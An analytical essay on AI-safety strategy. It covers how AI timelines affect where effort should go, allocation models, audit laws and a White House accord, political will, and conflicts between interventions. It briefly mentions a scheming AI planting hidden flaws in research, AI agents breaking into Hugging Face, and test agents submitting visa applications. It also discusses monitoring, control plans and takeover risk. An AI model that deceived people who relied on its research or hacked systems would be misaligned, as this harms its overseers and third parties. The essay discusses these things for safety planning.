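On Taylor's figures, the future is worth 1.29 times as much if transformative AI arrives in 2035 as it is if it arrives in 2027. On MacAskill's, the ratio is 1.54. If the two scenarios were equally likely, a researcher who could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario should prepare for 2027 instead only if she could cut the risk there by more than about 1.3 points (Taylor) or 1.5 points (MacAskill). The future is also worth more with arrival in 2035 than in 2045, by a ratio of 1.93 for Taylor and 1.58 for MacAskill. Taylor's four probabilities for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, not 0.14, which would lower her ratio to about 1.75. The values are lower for 2027 mainly because a few people might seize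 power during very rapid progress, and lower for 2045 mainly because authoritarian governments, particularly China's, would have more influence.

These estimates are judgements, and Taylor and MacAskill describe many of them as guesses. Taylor gives a 65 per cent chance that enough people with good values hold power in the 2035 scenario. MacAskill, who suspects that very few value systems are good enough, gives 19.5 per cent. Both say they could have rated 2027 highest if they had used a slightly different model or made the estimates on a different day. They care more about the conceptual point that anyone who wants to prevent a takeover should also consider how good the future would be afterwards.

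Their advice depends on what a person can offer and wants to achieve. Experienced researchers and policy specialists who want to prevent a takeover should focus on early arrival dates, because if little time is left the field will be short of people who can start at once. Funders with the same goal should focus on dates around 2035, since it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. A later date leaves time to start organisations and train staff, and may let funders pay AI systems to do safety research. People who want to improve the future in other ways should tentatively focus on 2045, because a takeover is less likely if the world has longer to prepare.

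More time also lets resources grow. Effective altruism, a philanthropic movement, supplies much of the field's money and staff. MacAskill and Taylor estimate that it has historically grown by 10 to 25 per cent a year. If that continued, its resources would be two to six times as large after eight years.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, more strongly favours preparing for early dates. The blogger tlevin set out his reasons in a post on Multiplier. If transformative AI arrives late, many more people, including world leaders, will have worked on its dangers by then, so each person working now adds less. If it arrives soon, people already know which companies and countries are likely to build it, roughly how it will work, and which politicians will be in charge, so they can choose more precisely what to do. Preparing for early dates also keeps more options open. Someone who prepares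 for 2027 can still turn to longer projects if nothing decisive has happened by 2030, but if transformative AI arrives in 2027, someone who prepared only for 2045 will have missed the chance to prepare for it.

Option value is weaker for work that has to start early to succeed. MacAskill and Taylor agree that research aimed at early arrival dates for transformative AI builds a community that can later turn to other problems. But a safety field in China will probably take many years to develop, and a politician may need to hold a junior office for years before winning a more influential one. People who postpone such work until they know transformative AI will arrive late will have lost those years.

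The example in tlevin's post shows how leverage can change whether someone should study first or start work. Someone is deciding whether to spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree that would make her 40 per cent more effective until the end of 2036. From a conversation with Greenblatt, tlevin takes rough figures for when people will make the most important decisions about AI: 15 per cent before 2029, 25 per cent from 2029 to 2032, 20 per cent from 2033 to 2036, and 40 per cent later. By studying, she would give up her influence over the first 15 per cent and have 40 per cent more influence over the next 45, a gain of 18, so the degree is slightly better than starting work. To account for leverage, tlevin then multiplies the weight of the period before 2029 by 3 and the weight of the period after 2036 by one third. Scaled to add up to 100 per cent, the weights become 44, 24, 19 and 13. She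 would now give up 44 to gain about 17, so starting work at once is better.

The 3 and the one third come from a survey that asked a slightly different question, and tlevin says they may be totally wrong. The two numbers imply that effort does nine times as much good in the earliest period as in the latest. The ratios MacAskill and Taylor calculated never reach two, but cover only the value of the future. Greenblatt's arguments are mostly about how much more risk a person can remove if transformative AI arrives early, and MacAskill and Taylor gave no figures for that. Nobody has measured it, so someone who trusts Greenblatt's arguments can reasonably give early dates much more weight than someone who doubts them.

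### Dividing effort between arrival dates

A group that knows roughly how likely each arrival date is, and how much leverage its work has at each, still has to decide how to divide its effort. Suppose that date i has probability pᵢ and leverage Lᵢ and receives a share xᵢ of the total. Suppose also that returns are logarithmic, which means that each doubling of effort adds the same amount of good. The expected good is then the sum of pᵢLᵢ log xᵢ over all the dates. A small extra amount of effort directed at date i adds good at the rate pᵢLᵢ/xᵢ. If this rate were higher at one date than at another, the group could do better by moving some effort to the first from the second. In the best division the rates are therefore equal, and each share is proportional to probability times leverage:

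xᵢ = pᵢLᵢ / (p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + … + pₙLₙ)

If early, middle and late dates have probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 and leverage of 1.5, 1 and 0.5, the products of probability and leverage are 0.45, 0.5 and 0.1, which add up to 1.05. The shares of that total are about 43, 48 and 10 per cent, which add up to 101 because of rounding.

If returns were linear, so that the thousandth researcher did as much good as the first, the group should spend its whole budget on the date with the largest product, which here is the middle date at 0.5. But if early leverage were 1.7 instead of 1.5, the early product would be 0.51, and the whole budget would have to move to the early date. With logarithmic returns, the same change would raise the early date's share only from 43 to 46 per cent. Nobody can tell a leverage of 1.5 from one of 1.7, so a group that believes returns diminish can be much more comfortable with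 rough estimates.

The shares apply to everyone's combined effort, so a donor with a small sum should look at what others already support and give to whichever date is furthest below its share. Leverage in the formula must then exclude neglect, or the donor will count neglect twice. The factor of 3 in tlevin's example partly reflects neglect, so it cannot go into the formula unchanged. The formula also assumes that each effort helps at only one date, but an auditor who trains for 2027 will probably still be useful in 2035.

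A group can divide its effort in these proportions even if each member prepares for only one date. Out of a hundred people, about 43 could prepare only for the early date. People who agree on the forecast may still choose different work because their positions differ. Someone who already works at a frontier developer can change its practices this year, while a school student can hardly affect what happens in 2027 and may do better to study for a career.

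*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) applies the assumption of logarithmic returns to problems whose difficulty is very uncertain. The assumption is justified if, for example, a problem might take anything from 10 to 10,000 researcher-years, and each doubling within that range is equally likely to be the one that solves it. Each doubling of effort then adds about ten percentage points to the chance of success, whether from 20 researcher-years to 40 or from 2,000 to 4,000. The extra chance from one more researcher-year is proportional to 1/x, where x is all the work that people will do before they need the solution.

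Cotton-Barratt used this to compare work for AI that arrives *soon* (within twenty years) with work for AI that arrives *later* (in the fifty years after that). In his first model, he multiplied three ratios, using the median of his colleagues' estimates for each. They estimated that early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival. They also estimated that present work could be targeted 1.5 times as well at early arrival, because people could see more clearly what would help. Finally, they estimated that late arrival would receive ten times as much work in total, so an extra year of work for early arrival would do ten times as much good. The product is 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so extra work for early arrival was about three times as valuable.

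In his second model, Cotton-Barratt assumed that work attracts more work, so increasing the work on a problem by 1 per cent today also makes the total 1 per cent larger at every later date. With logarithmic returns, that 1 per cent is equally valuable whether the solution is due in ten years or in fifty, so only the probabilities and the work already done matter. His colleagues' median estimate was that people had done three times as much work on late arrival as on early arrival. The value of work for early arrival relative to work for late arrival is therefore 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which makes work for late arrival about one and a half times as valuable. He expected the truth to lie between the two models.

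The individual estimates varied so much that replacing one colleague's figures with another's could reverse the conclusion. The first model gives about 0.12 with the lowest estimates for all three ratios and about 150 with the highest. Forecasts have also changed, and Ord's median is now 2038, only three years after Cotton-Barratt's early period ends. If early and late arrival were equally likely and the other estimates still held, the two models would give 15 and 3, and both would favour early arrival. But those other estimates are as old as the original forecasts, and Cotton-Barratt warns that his models' results depend heavily on the assumption of logarithmic returns.

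Cook and Corlouer used a different model, in which a single funder divides its money between research and influence over AI developers and invests the rest. The chance of success rises with preparation along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. The funder chooses how much to spend each year to maximise the chance of success, averaged over all possible arrival dates. Its best average annual spending between 2022 and 2030, as a percentage of its capital, was roughly as follows.

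| Difficulty of making AI safe | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5–6.5% |

Funders in the field were spending at most 3 per cent a year at the time, which was too slow in every case, though the harm varied. Cook and Corlouer found that the best schedule was about 39 per cent better than spending a constant 4 per cent a year if the problem was of medium difficulty and the median forecast for transformative AI was 2030. It was less than 2 per cent better if the problem was hard and the median was 2050.

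The S-shaped curve explains why a funder might sometimes bet on an unlikely date. With logarithmic returns, the first bit of effort does the most good, so a funder should put some effort toward every date. On an S-shaped curve, the first bit may do almost nothing, so a funder may do better to concentrate on dates by which it can reach the steep part. Cook and Corlouer found that a funder who expects transformative AI soon should still, in some cases, save its money for late arrival. These are cases where the problem is hard, a few decades of preparation would greatly raise the chance of success, other risks are low, and influence either is unimportant or will not become much more expensive. The opposite bet, on early arrival, makes sense when influence is essential and either fades quickly or soon becomes expensive.

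The results also depend on about forty inputs that the user must supply. Cook spent as little as five minutes on some of his. An earlier model, in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, gave a best rate of at most 5 per cent a year, even if AI arrived early. Cook and Corlouer thought their model's biggest weakness was its poor treatment of research funded by others. They also assumed that the funder cannot change the arrival date, so the model leaves out one of the main purposes of an agreement to limit training.

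Cook and Corlouer also simplified by modeling a funder's savings as growing smoothly, which leaves out the risk of losing the money while waiting to spend it. More than half of the wealth they counted belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt the month after they published.

### Leaving unfinished research for AI to complete

Vladimir Nesov (2025) argues in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* that research on the foundations of alignment can be worthwhile even for people who expect transformative AI within two or three years. AI systems that can do research may appear before the most dangerous ones. People could then direct these systems to problems they had already made clear, even problems they were decades away from solving themselves. Without such problems, they would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what is worth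 studying. On this view, foundational research first becomes useful when it produces a well-stated problem, which takes considerably less time than a finished theory.

The argument depends on someone assigning this work to AI systems. Nikola Jurkovic, in a reply to Nesov, expects the leaders of AI companies to decide what their AI systems study. Researchers who want those leaders to take up a neglected theory would then have to win their respect before the systems exist. He also advises researchers to postpone projects that need a lot of engineering, because AI will make engineering cheap. John Wentworth thinks company leaders will matter less, because outside researchers can use the models if even one leading company sells access. Lucas Teixeira answers that companies may keep most of their computing power for their own research. Thane Ruthenis adds that they may stop selling access to their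 most capable models, because of misuse or because they can earn more by using the models themselves.

People also have to be able to trust the results. A scheming AI system, which Hobbhahn's plan is meant to exclude, could put a hidden flaw in the theory that is supposed to help people deal with such systems. If people cannot rule out scheming, they need solutions that are much easier to check than to find. Mathematical proofs often are, but it is harder to check whether a theorem describes the real danger. Researchers who plan to leave work to AI should therefore spend some of their time working out how to judge its answers.

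Charbel-Raphaël, another commenter, accepts that a half-finished theory is better than nothing but thinks that early arrival makes long-term research about ten times less useful. Time spent on theory is time not spent on monitoring present systems or on policy, and a mistaken theory could mislead the AI that inherits it. If he is right about the factor of ten, and there is a 30 per cent chance that AI arrives too early for people to finish the research, handing the unfinished work to AI raises the expected value of the research from 0.7 to 0.73 of what it would be with unlimited time. At 90 per cent, the value rises from 0.1 to 0.19. Nesov's argument therefore makes little difference to someone who shares Ord's forecast, but it nearly doubles the value of foundational research for someone who is almost certain of an early arrival.

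AI systems that do research could shorten only some kinds of work. One commenter compares foundational research with the study of ageing, where scientists must follow slow changes over many years. AI could analyse the measurements quickly, but only if people had started collecting them long before. In the illustrative portfolio, AI could help with the mathematics and with the design of verification tools, and could draft an audit law in minutes, but legislators would still have to pass the law and two governments would still have to agree to a treaty.

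## What interventions require of institutions

An *institutional requirement* is what an intervention needs from institutions to work. Someone with authority must choose the intervention, by a procedure that makes the choice valid. An organisation must have the staff and money to carry it out, and the people who could stop it must keep consenting for as long as it has to last.

The Illinois audit law illustrates all four. The legislature has authority over companies that operate in the state, and enacting the law took a vote in each house and the governor's signature. The legislature chose an existing body, the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, to run the scheme. The Daily Herald reported that the largest developers pay for the administration through fees. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, and according to Latham & Watkins (2026) the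 penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, a $1 million penalty is 0.2 per cent of that revenue.

Consent is the doubtful requirement, because the audits do not begin until 2028 and opponents in Washington have time to undo the law before then. In December 2025 President Trump ordered a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would have barred states from placing new obligations on AI developers in several areas, including outside audits. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two authors, announced a change on 19 November that would let more protective state laws survive, but she has not yet released the full text.

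People with no formal vote on a measure can also withhold consent. In Utah, a bill that would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents cleared a state House committee without dissent. The White House then wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that the bill was "unfixable", and it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Utah's legislature had the authority and the procedure to pass the bill. Its sponsor, Doug Fiefia, has since unseated a state senator and plans to reintroduce it.

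The five interventions in the illustrative portfolio need very different things.

| Intervention | Authority | Procedure | Staff and money | Lasting consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundational alignment research | Research groups and their funders | A grant or a hiring decision | Researchers, perhaps for a decade | Funders willing to wait years for a result |
| Audit law | Congress and the president | Votes in both houses, then a signature | A regulator and enough qualified auditors | Later Congresses, and courts that uphold the law |
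| Verification technology | Funders and chip makers, later both governments | Research grants, then decisions about chip design | Hardware engineers, then inspectors | Chip makers and the countries where the chips are |
| US–China limit on training | The leaders of both countries | Negotiation, then approval under each country's law | Negotiators, inspectors and domestic regulators | Both governments, through changes of leader |
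| Auditor training | Universities and non-profits | A funding decision and approval of the course | Teachers who know how to audit | Funders, and a law that keeps auditors in demand |

Strength in three of the parts cannot make up for the absence of the fourth. An easier procedure also tends to produce weaker consent. For example, a US treaty with China needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, which is very hard to get. The president could sign a less formal agreement alone, but the next president could abandon it just as easily.

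### How long a law takes

Two state laws on frontier developers each took almost two years to go from proposal to effect.

According to Digital Policy Alert, legislators introduced Senate Bill 315, the bill that became the Illinois law, in January 2025 to amend a law on predatory loans, and replaced its contents with rules for AI in May 2026. A better starting date for the law is 3 February 2026, when Senator Mary Edly-Allen introduced the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026), a separate bill with the same title as the eventual law.

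The legislature acted quickly once it took up the matter. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), Edly-Allen filed the first amendment on 11 May, the Senate passed the bill 52 to 5 on 21 May, and the House passed it 110 to 0 on 27 May. Both houses had agreed on the text by 29 May, eighteen days after the first amendment, and the governor signed the bill on 6 July.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the duties to file disclosures and protect whistleblowers begin on 1 January 2027, and the duties to publish a safety framework and undergo audits begin a year later. Of the 697 days between Edly-Allen's first bill and the first day of the audit duty, 544 come after the governor's signature. Legislators added part of this wait during the final negotiations, when they moved the starting date from 2027 to 2028. The extra year is harmful if transformative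 AI arrives soon, but it also gives universities longer to train auditors.

New York spent more of its time deciding. Its legislators introduced the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 5 March 2025, according to *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki, and passed it that June. Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign it until 19 December. A New York governor can negotiate changes to a bill after it passes, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains, and Hochul used this power to rewrite most of the act. She opened the talks with a near copy of a California law, City & State New York (2025) reported, and the final text is still based on that law. Andrews, writing for an association of privacy professionals, attributes the final act's weaker requirements partly to pressure from the technology industry.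 Hochul signed the agreed amendments in March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| Measure | Proposal | Signature | Outside auditors or main duties | Time from proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | 3 February 2026 | 6 July 2026 | 1 January 2028 | 23 months |
| New York RAISE Act | 5 March 2025 | 19 December 2025 | 1 January 2027 | 22 months |
| White House accord | no public draft | 29 September 2026 | 31 December 2026 | 3 months from signature |

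Two laws are a small sample, and both had the unusual advantage that legislators could copy a text California had already written. A legislature that has to write its own rules may well take longer. Even two years could be too long, because if Lifland and his colleagues are right that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive during 2027, the audit duty in Illinois will begin after such a system exists.

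### An accord without enforcement

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in the last row of the table, took far less time. President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it on 29 September 2026. It is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

Each company promised four layers of control. It will monitor its models during training and deployment, partly to keep them from hacking into other systems. An internal team and an independent outside auditor or evaluator will each check that the monitoring works. A committee of the company's board will read the reports and see that someone fixes the problems. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method.

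Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). On 3 December, officials and the companies agreed on dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company is to form its internal team and hire its outside auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. Each company also "will aim to" have its board committee review compliance by then.

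If the companies keep to this schedule, they will have outside auditors a year before Illinois requires any. The accord could be this quick because it required so little of institutions. Chief executives already had authority over their own companies, joining took only a signature, and the companies had the money. But their consent may not last, because a company that finds its auditor inconvenient can leave. A law takes longer mainly because it is designed to bind people who would rather not comply.

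Even voluntary measures can be scaled back before they are signed. In June 2026, Trump signed an executive order that encourages developers to give the government access to new models 30 days before release. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that earlier drafts asked for 90 days.

### A scale of political will

*Political will* is how much actors with authority will give up for safety. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes five plans, each suited to a different level of political will. That level determines how long people can work on making AI safe before they have to advance it further.

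| Plan | Who has to act | Time gained | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Many governments, in strong cooperation | About 10 years | Heavy investment in safety while AI advances slowly under control |
| B | The US government | 1–3 years | A concentrated safety effort |
| C | The leaders of the leading AI company | 2–9 months | The company spends its lead on safety, then quickly hands further work to AI systems |
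| D | A small team inside a company | Almost none | The team uses a little computing power to get safety research out of AI and to prepare a handover that might be safe |
| E | Almost nobody | None | People outside try to raise political will |

Greenblatt estimated the risk of an AI takeover at 7 per cent under Plan A, about 45 per cent under Plan D, which is roughly the present situation, and 75 per cent under Plan E. He later raised his estimate for Plan A to about 19 per cent in figures for *AI 2040*, a scenario that works out such a plan in detail.

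He concluded that people should focus most of their effort on Plans C and D. The reasoning resembles the formula for dividing effort between arrival dates, with plans in place of dates. Under Plan A, much of the danger is gone and governments have a decade to deal with the rest. Under Plans C and D, a few employees and managers at AI companies have very little time, so their preparation matters a great deal.

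The illustrative portfolio fits this conclusion poorly. The agreement with China and the verification tools belong to Plan A, and foundational research would benefit most from the ten years that Plan A allows. The audit law needs the American government to act, though much less forcefully than under Plan B. Hobbhahn's plan, which assumed no treaty and a delay of at most three months, fits Greenblatt's advice much better.

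One objection to Greenblatt's method is that it treats political will as fixed, when it depends partly on what people do. His figures allow a rough comparison between reducing risk at a given level of political will and trying to raise that level. If, for illustration, there is an even chance that the world ends up in Plan D, a researcher who cuts the risk under Plan D from 45 to 44 per cent reduces the total risk by half a percentage point. An advocate who shifts one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A reduces the total risk by 0.38 points on Greenblatt's original figures, and by 0.26 on the later ones. To match the researcher, the advocate would have to shift 1.3 and 1.9 points respectively.

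The argument depends on whether an advocate can do that, which nobody has measured. A shift of one point from Plan E to Plan D is worth 0.30 points, about as much as a shift from D to A, and is probably far easier to achieve. It requires a company that was doing almost nothing about safety to start supporting a small safety team, whereas the shift to Plan A requires governments to cooperate on a scale they have not attempted with AI. The reply is therefore strongest for the shift from E to D. Greenblatt agrees with it there, since he recommends working on political will if Plan E describes the actual situation.

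Another reason to accept Greenblatt's conclusion is that the methods a small team develops for Plan D would still be useful if governments later took charge, while a draft treaty is useless if nobody will negotiate. But this argument doesn't account for differences in people's skills. A lawyer who knows Congress well can do little to help a company monitor its models, so she may reasonably work on Plan B even if she accepts all of his estimates.

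### Policy windows

Political will can also change suddenly. The political scientist John Kingdon gave the standard account of how this happens. His *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) describes three largely independent streams: the problems that officials notice, the proposals that specialists have worked out, and politics, including elections, the public mood and who holds office. When the three come together, a *policy window* opens and a stalled proposal can become law. Windows tend to close soon, because attention shifts or officials feel they have done enough. There is rarely time to write a good proposal after a window opens, so the people who succeed usually have a proposal ready and wait for a problem to attach it to.

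In July 2026, many AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Between May and August, agents that Anthropic was testing submitted twenty incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026).

The proposals that moved first were ones that people had already prepared. Trahan and her Republican colleague Jay Obernolte had a draft ready by 4 June, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) shows, and they introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. They might have done so without the incidents. But the changes Trahan later proposed go further than the original. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), she wants to expand incident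 reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help to build their successors. The accord also relied on outside audits, an idea that specialists had worked on for years.

Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll from the November elections in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Some of that concern was about electricity and water rather than rogue agents, since voters also passed more than forty ballot measures to restrict data centres. The Democrats won both houses. More than two dozen members of both parties have joined a new House caucus on AI safety, which plans to respond quickly when AI systems malfunction and to advise Congress.

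So far, though, the window has produced no binding federal rule. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported on 2 December that Congress had still not passed comprehensive legislation. The president preferred what he called self-policing. The task force he set up in October is considering mandatory incident reports, but its recommendations are not due until early February. The new majorities, of at least 259 in the House and 56 in the Senate, would need about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators to override a veto. Incoming committee chairs have also lobbied against a special House panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions, much as Chinese departments did over emissions trading.

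Kingdon's account therefore explains well which proposals officials took up. But a proposal may fail even when it is ready and an alarming event has happened. The incidents made many more people want a law, but they did not change who has the authority to sign one. A crisis is not always necessary, either. Illinois legislators passed their audit law in May, before the attack on Hugging Face, with hardly any opposition.

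Some proposals appeared without long preparation. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban the release of superintelligent AI and to pause advanced development until a new federal agency exists. Legislators can write such a bill quickly if they leave the hard questions for later, such as how the agency would recognise a forbidden system. An agreement with China could not be improvised, because it has to wait for the verification tools.

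### Whether political will is the bottleneck

Some advocates who brief officials on the dangers of AI now argue that political will has replaced research as the bottleneck. They say companies already know of useful safety measures that they do not apply, so another discovery would also go unused. In their view, competition discourages any company from adopting these measures alone, and only governments can make all companies adopt them. The advocates add that AI will soon speed up research but can do little to speed up agreement between people. They also doubt that a disaster would persuade officials who had never thought about the danger, because people act on an event only if it confirms something they already half believe.

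Events in 2026 partly support them. The audit law in Illinois did not depend on a scientific advance, and neither would a national version. The forum post *Our current big stupid* makes a related complaint, that there is little serious discussion of which policies would suit a world much more concerned about AI. Most people who work on AI governance concentrate on what seems politically acceptable now. If concern rises sharply, governments may be willing to act but have no adequate policies to adopt.

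That complaint also counts against the bottleneck claim, because preparing policies is largely research. If political will is going to rise anyway, the best use of the time before it does may be to finish the proposals. The blog Bayesian Investor predicts, with little confidence, that the world is roughly on track for the series of alarms needed to frighten governments into something like Plan A. Someone who shares that view should spend less on persuasion and more on verification tools. Campaigns can also do harm. They may make AI safety partisan or commit a government to badly designed rules, and officials may stop trusting a researcher they come to see as a campaigner.

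Some interventions depend on technical work that hasn't been done. Brundage and his colleagues consider the two highest levels of audit infeasible today, and a government could not make them feasible by ordering them. Nobody knows how to align systems far more capable than people. In his later estimate, Greenblatt puts the chance of takeover at almost one in five even with ten years to work on the problem.

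The claim is most convincing when applied to particular interventions rather than the whole field. The main obstacle to a national audit law is the lack of a president who would sign it. A limit on training lacks both willing governments and a reliable way to detect cheating, so solving one problem would not be enough. Foundational research doesn't need political approval. Auditor training can begin with very little political will, and if Congress passed an audit law next month, the shortage of qualified auditors would immediately become the obstacle.

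## How interventions obstruct one another

Two interventions are *institutionally incompatible* if each would work alone, but giving one what it needs from an institution takes away what the other needs from that institution. Suppose a tax office promises secrecy to people who confess to hidden income, and also publishes the names of everyone who ever hid income. Either policy could work alone, but together they fail because people won't confess if their names will then be published.

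Two measures are incompatible if they would still get in each other's way when everyone had the same aims and plenty of money. Incompatibility therefore differs from competition for resources, which more money can resolve. If an audit law and an international inspectorate both need the same hundred engineers, a funder can pay to train another hundred, but more money would not help the tax office. Incompatibility also differs from disagreement. A mathematician who thinks audit laws are useless does not stop anyone from passing one, while a single official may sincerely want two measures that cannot work together.

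Two incompatible measures make a strategy inconsistent, but planners easily overlook the conflict because each measure looks sound on its own. Most real conflicts are partial, and redesigning either measure may reduce them.

### Agreements between developers and competition law

In September 2026 Dario Amodei called on frontier developers to slow down so that safety research could catch up. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that an agreement among competitors to slow development can look like an agreement to restrict output, which would violate the Sherman Act, the main American competition law. Competition law obstructs a coordinated slowdown by requiring rivals to decide their speed separately. But it is also a safeguard, because it limits how much power a few companies can gather.

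Amodei therefore asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal agencies that enforce competition law, said that people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an exemption at the same time. He feared that the regulations would keep new competitors out (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse. Nine days after Amodei published his essay, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) described a suit claiming that the four companies had coordinated a slowdown, potentially harming their paying subscribers. AI companies have approached both Congress and federal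 regulators about a broad exemption that would let them slow down together (Koenig, 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

Many competition lawyers reply that developers need no exemption, because the law already allows them to work together on safety. OpenAI's chief lobbyist said his company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for weeks without a waiver. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cites a 2014 statement by the federal authorities that companies could share technical information about cyberattacks with little legal risk. Developers could presumably warn each other about dangerous model behaviour in the same way. But the statement does not settle whether they may agree on how fast to develop models or when to release them.

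A model by the economist Li Gan gives a reason to think that such an agreement matters more than the conversations. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers during the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer gains from arriving first but bears only part of the danger that its speed creates. When they race, they spend half their computing power on research to make AI more capable, get through the period in 18 months and run a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. If one developer almost stops this research, the others slow down only partly, and the risk falls to 57 per cent. If a rule holds all three to the same low level of research, the period lasts 69 months and the risk is 6 per cent.

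Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so neither figure is evidence about the real danger. The comparison between one developer and three is more informative. At each of the three levels of restraint he tried, a developer acting alone reduced risk less than a third as much as a common rule did.

Lawyers disagree about whether courts would accept such a rule if the companies wrote it themselves. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* quotes John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, who thinks the companies harmed their case by talking about slowing down when they could have presented slower releases as a side effect of joint safety procedures. David Lawrence, a former Justice Department official, argues that an agreement to prevent a catastrophe promotes competition and that the law therefore protects it. In Europe, carmakers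 who had worked together on reducing emissions paid about a billion dollars in fines because they had agreed not to do better than the law required. People often cite the case as a warning to companies that cooperate, but the carmakers held back a protection, whereas AI developers would hold back a dangerous capability.

Even if Lawrence is right, a company that cannot predict the verdict may prefer not to cooperate with its competitors. Lawfare describes a leading developer that expects to slow down or pause if others at the frontier verifiably do the same, and argues that uncertainty about competition law discourages this kind of cooperation. A legislature could remove the uncertainty by setting the pace itself, since the companies would no longer need to agree on one. To address Ferguson's concern, it would have to write the limit so that it did not protect the current leaders from new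 competitors.

### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

Protecting an AI model from theft can obstruct outside scrutiny, because both depend on the developer's control over who knows what. Scrutiny works best when many sceptical people can learn how the model works, but preventing theft means letting as few people as possible learn how to copy it.

METR's work on its Frontier Risk Report shows how this control limits scrutiny. One of its evaluators explains on the blog Planned Obsolescence that METR had to justify in advance how each piece of information it wanted to publish bore on the risk of misalignment. It could ask companies about dangers it already suspected, but it could not simply ask them to describe their training in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers. Because the companies could also remove information from the report, for months only a very small group at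 METR could discuss the evidence. In one exercise the group was a single employee, who hid his impressions from his manager for three weeks. Once more people could discuss the findings, they raised many considerations the small group had missed.

The best answer to this problem is that thieves mostly want the weights, while evaluators can learn a great deal from training methods and test results without holding a copy. *AI 2040* proposes opening nearly all AI research to everyone while keeping the weights hidden even from researchers. The METR evaluator likes the idea but admits that it would destroy extremely valuable trade secrets and much of the United States' lead over China. Hiding the weights while sharing the methods therefore removes only part of the conflict, because a rival who learns a better training method may not need to steal the model.

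Secrecy about methods may also keep developers racing. In Gan's model, if all developers published their discoveries about capabilities immediately, none could get ahead, and they would slow to the same pace as under a common rule. Gan warns that in practice companies would delay publication or keep some research private, and foreign competitors would read whatever was published. Still, the result suggests that an auditor who keeps a company's research secret helps preserve the advantage the company is racing for.

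Confidential audits are a workable compromise. Auditors see the company's methods but publish only their conclusions. This allows much more scrutiny than publication alone would, but it isolates the auditors, as it did METR's staff. A group of auditors from several organisations, all bound by the same confidentiality rules, could at least discuss the evidence with each other.

### A race with China and an agreement with China

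A lasting limit on AI training requires Beijing to believe that Washington will also hold back. American controls on chip exports, and the rhetoric that often comes with them, give Beijing reasons to doubt this. In a paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI, that they have a large lead in computing power, and that they should not make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. A Chinese official who has read this may see an American proposal to freeze training as a way to preserve the American lead. Sullivan's remark that Chinese officials see such offers as traps fits this explanation.

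*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the usual case for racing to superintelligence undermines itself. That case assumes that the first country with superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and want above all to survive. If so, a government that is losing has strong reason to attack its rival's data centres or chip factories before the rival finishes. The winner must also control a hastily built system powerful enough to defeat a great power. If it succeeds, whoever directs the system may be too powerful for the country's own democracy to restrain.

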